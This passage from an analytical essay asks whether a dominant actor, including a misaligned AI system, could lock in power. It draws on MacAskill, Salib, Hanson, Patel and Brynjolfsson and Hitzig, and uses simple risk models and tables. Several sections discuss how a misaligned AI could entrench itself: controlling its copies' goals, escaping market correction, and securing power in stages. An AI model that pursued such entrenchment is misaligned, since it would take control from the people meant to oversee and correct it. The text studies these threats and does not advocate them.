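There is little sign so far of AI holding back, and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests the opposite. Today's systems may lack the goals Salib has in mind, or the freedom to act on them.

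His argument matters more for permanence than for how quickly AI improves. The plan in *AGI and Lock-in* starts with an AGI that reliably has the intended goals. A misaligned system exists because its developers failed to achieve this. Before it could safely build a better version of itself, it would have to solve the problem they failed to solve. It might succeed, especially if it were a much better researcher than they were. Until then, it would have to either fall behind or risk building a successor with different goals.

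### Lost knowledge

Lockheed lost production experience as its workers left or changed jobs. A stored AI system keeps everything it had learned when someone saved it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A company made up of AI systems could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together, with all their unwritten know-how. A central system could then absorb what each copy had learned. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporations haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Patel is only 25 percent sure that his picture is roughly right.

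Copying a trained model is easy today, but combining what a million copies learn separately is much more speculative. If the copies can't combine it, each has only a small part of the total. Outsiders would also keep some knowledge. For example, a leader that bought its chipmaking machines from ASML would not have the skill to build them.

Perfect storage also makes knowledge easier to steal. No rival could have taken the skills of Lockheed's workforce overnight, but someone who steals an AI system's parameters gets everything the system had learned by then. A leader whose knowledge was stored this way would depend heavily on keeping it secret.

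### Habits that no longer fit

Kasper's engineers kept treating a new kind of machine as a variant of the old one. Hanson thinks this sort of rigidity is very general, and sees it in brains, software, product designs and species. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes that as systems adapt to their current conditions, they become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. If he is right, an AI system that spent a century adapting to the world it ruled would cope badly when that world changed.

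Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist, disagrees, citing Linux, which began as a way to run the Unix operating system on personal computers with Intel's 386 processor. After decades of changes, it runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android phones, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Hanson replies that programs like Linux last because their basic structure still suits the job, and that programmers mostly have to start from scratch when a job needs a different one.

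Unlike Kasper, an AI system could start again from an older copy that had adapted less. It would lose whatever it had learned since, except what it had recorded in a form the older copy could use, and that loss may be serious.

Copies can also make rigidity worse. A thousand copies of one Kasper engineer would all have dismissed Canon's better machine. In Sah and Stiglitz's example, 99 percent of good projects got funding when an inventor needed a yes from only one of three independent investors. If the investors were copies that saw the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the figure would fall to 80 percent, because the second and third opinions would add nothing. A system could make its copies think differently, but it would then have to keep them from developing different goals as well.

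### The costs of size

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because too much of the necessary knowledge is local. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream, but head office doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to weaken this argument by turning local knowledge into data that a company can send to headquarters, and by letting headquarters use far more data.

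Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns all of its N shops with an arrangement in which each local manager owns one. Headquarters can process information about only K of the shops. For those, coordination with the other shops multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager who owns a shop could still earn a fraction α of the uncoordinated return without any help from headquarters. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

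λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by more than 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 shops, but by only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Much simpler software has already had this effect. In the 1980s, each Mrs. Fields Cookies store received instructions from a computer system at headquarters on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of the founders said the managers' job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

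Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why control might stay local. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Nobody can write a plan that covers every contingency. The law may also require a human judge or pilot. They expect most of these limits to matter less as AI improves, and the legal ones would restrain only a system that obeyed the law.

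In their model, managers are separate people who put in more effort when they own something. Copies of an AI system with a common goal wouldn't need that incentive, so central control should be even easier for them. But copies may not have a common goal. Salib imagines a system whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, so each copy it makes competes with it for metal. He thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. If the goal were instead for metal to be bent, no matter who bends it, the copies would have no reason to compete. Even then, he notes, large groups such as governments and corporations often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals.

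Patel also accepts Branwen's argument that size is limited because a company's internal plans can drift away from reality until profits and losses correct them. A system that had eliminated all its rivals would no longer face this correction. It could become very badly run and still stay in power, because nobody could exploit its mistakes. Nokia's bad decisions were fatal partly because customers could buy a phone from someone else. Mistakes would still threaten a ruling system if they ruined the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

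### New technology

Kodak's advantage lost its value when digital cameras replaced film. MacAskill points out that new inventions can't keep displacing leaders forever if there is a limit to what anyone can invent. He calls the end point technological maturity, when civilization has made essentially every major discovery. New inventions would become rarer well before that point, and after it they would no longer displace whoever was in power. Better forecasting would also protect a leader from floods, epidemics and its own errors.

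But the leader first has to get there. MacAskill expects AGI to compress much technological development into years or decades, which would make the transition short but turbulent. Suppose an ordinary decade of progress has a 20 percent chance of producing something that ruins the leader. If a hundred years of progress arrived in ten years, the leader would have only about an 11 percent chance of surviving that decade (0.8¹⁰).

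An AI leader should handle new discoveries better than earlier market leaders did, because it would make many of them itself and could prepare for them. But Kodak was also early to digital cameras, and it still declined because so many other companies could make them. A leading AI system would have the same problem if a new method let its rivals match it with a small fraction of its hardware.

### Outside force

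Judges, armies and foreign coalitions can bring down a leader only while they have enough power of their own. MacAskill describes two ways this check could disappear.

In one scenario, a single country, company or alliance comes to dominate the world, so that no outsiders remain. It could prevent rebellion by choosing the preferences of its subjects, most of whom would probably be AI systems. MacAskill expects such a dictatorship to need little surveillance, because its population would sincerely support it. A misaligned system could perhaps choose the preferences of its own copies and successors, if it had solved the problem that Salib describes, but it would still have to deal with people, whom it had not designed.

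The other is defense-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks this could be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. On Earth it has never lasted. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

Defense-dominance makes a lead last longer but makes domination harder, because it protects the leader's rivals too. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. A leader with 60 percent of the world's military power is safe, but it can't conquer a united opposition with the other 40 percent, since that would take 120 percent. It could conquer four opponents with 10 percent each, one after another, if they failed to unite.

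Those opponents would have AI too, and they could store copies and plan ahead as the leader does. MacAskill suggests that two countries might bind themselves permanently to a treaty by building all their military and police AI to obey it and letting each other verify this. The distribution of power could then stay the same for a very long time without anyone ruling the world. Hanson doubts that even a ruler of the whole Earth would last forever, because he expects it to meet competition from aliens in about a billion years.

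### Ten safe years, then twenty

MacAskill argues that leaders could secure their power in stages, without removing every threat at the start. The leaders of a world government might first make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knows how to hold power indefinitely.

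The outcome depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. The table gives the leader's chance of still being in power when the risk over the first ten years is 10 percent:

| Stages | Total years | Risk stays at 10% per decade | Risk stays at 10% per stage | Risk halves at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
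| 5 | 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | practically 0 | 35% | 81% |

If the risk halves at each stage, the leader's chance of staying in power never falls below about 81 percent, no matter how many stages there are. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the leader eventually loses power, even though the stages keep getting longer. This second case is still quite favorable to the leader, because the yearly risk keeps falling. The tenth stage lasts 5,120 years, so a 10 percent risk over that stage is far smaller per year than the risk the leader faced at the beginning.

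The risk can also fall too slowly to keep the leader in power forever. If it is 10 percent in the first stage, half of that 10 percent in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the leader is certain to lose power eventually. But the leader has a 74 percent chance of lasting through the first ten stages, or 10,230 years, which most people would call permanent.

History offers only limited evidence that the risk of losing power falls with time. African rulers became safer the longer they ruled, at least before 1990, but empires and other premodern states did not become safer with age. Arbesman's empires fit the column with a constant risk per decade. In MacAskill's own example, which concerns values rather than rulers, the framers of the US Constitution helped some of their liberal ideals to last for 250 years, and AI could carry those ideals much further if the United States built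 it first. A misaligned system's goals might likewise outlast the system if it managed to pass them on.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, also from 2025, MacAskill adds that people could use the same process to keep their options open. The leading country might pause AI development for one month, use that month to decide whether it needs another, and keep extending the pause for as long as the reasons held. A reader replied that people who oppose a long pause would then fight the short one, because they could see that it might be extended.

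Opponents of a rising AI system would have the same reason to act early. If the risk halves at each stage, the leader has about a 19 percent chance of ever losing power, and more than three-quarters of that chance falls in the first 30 years.
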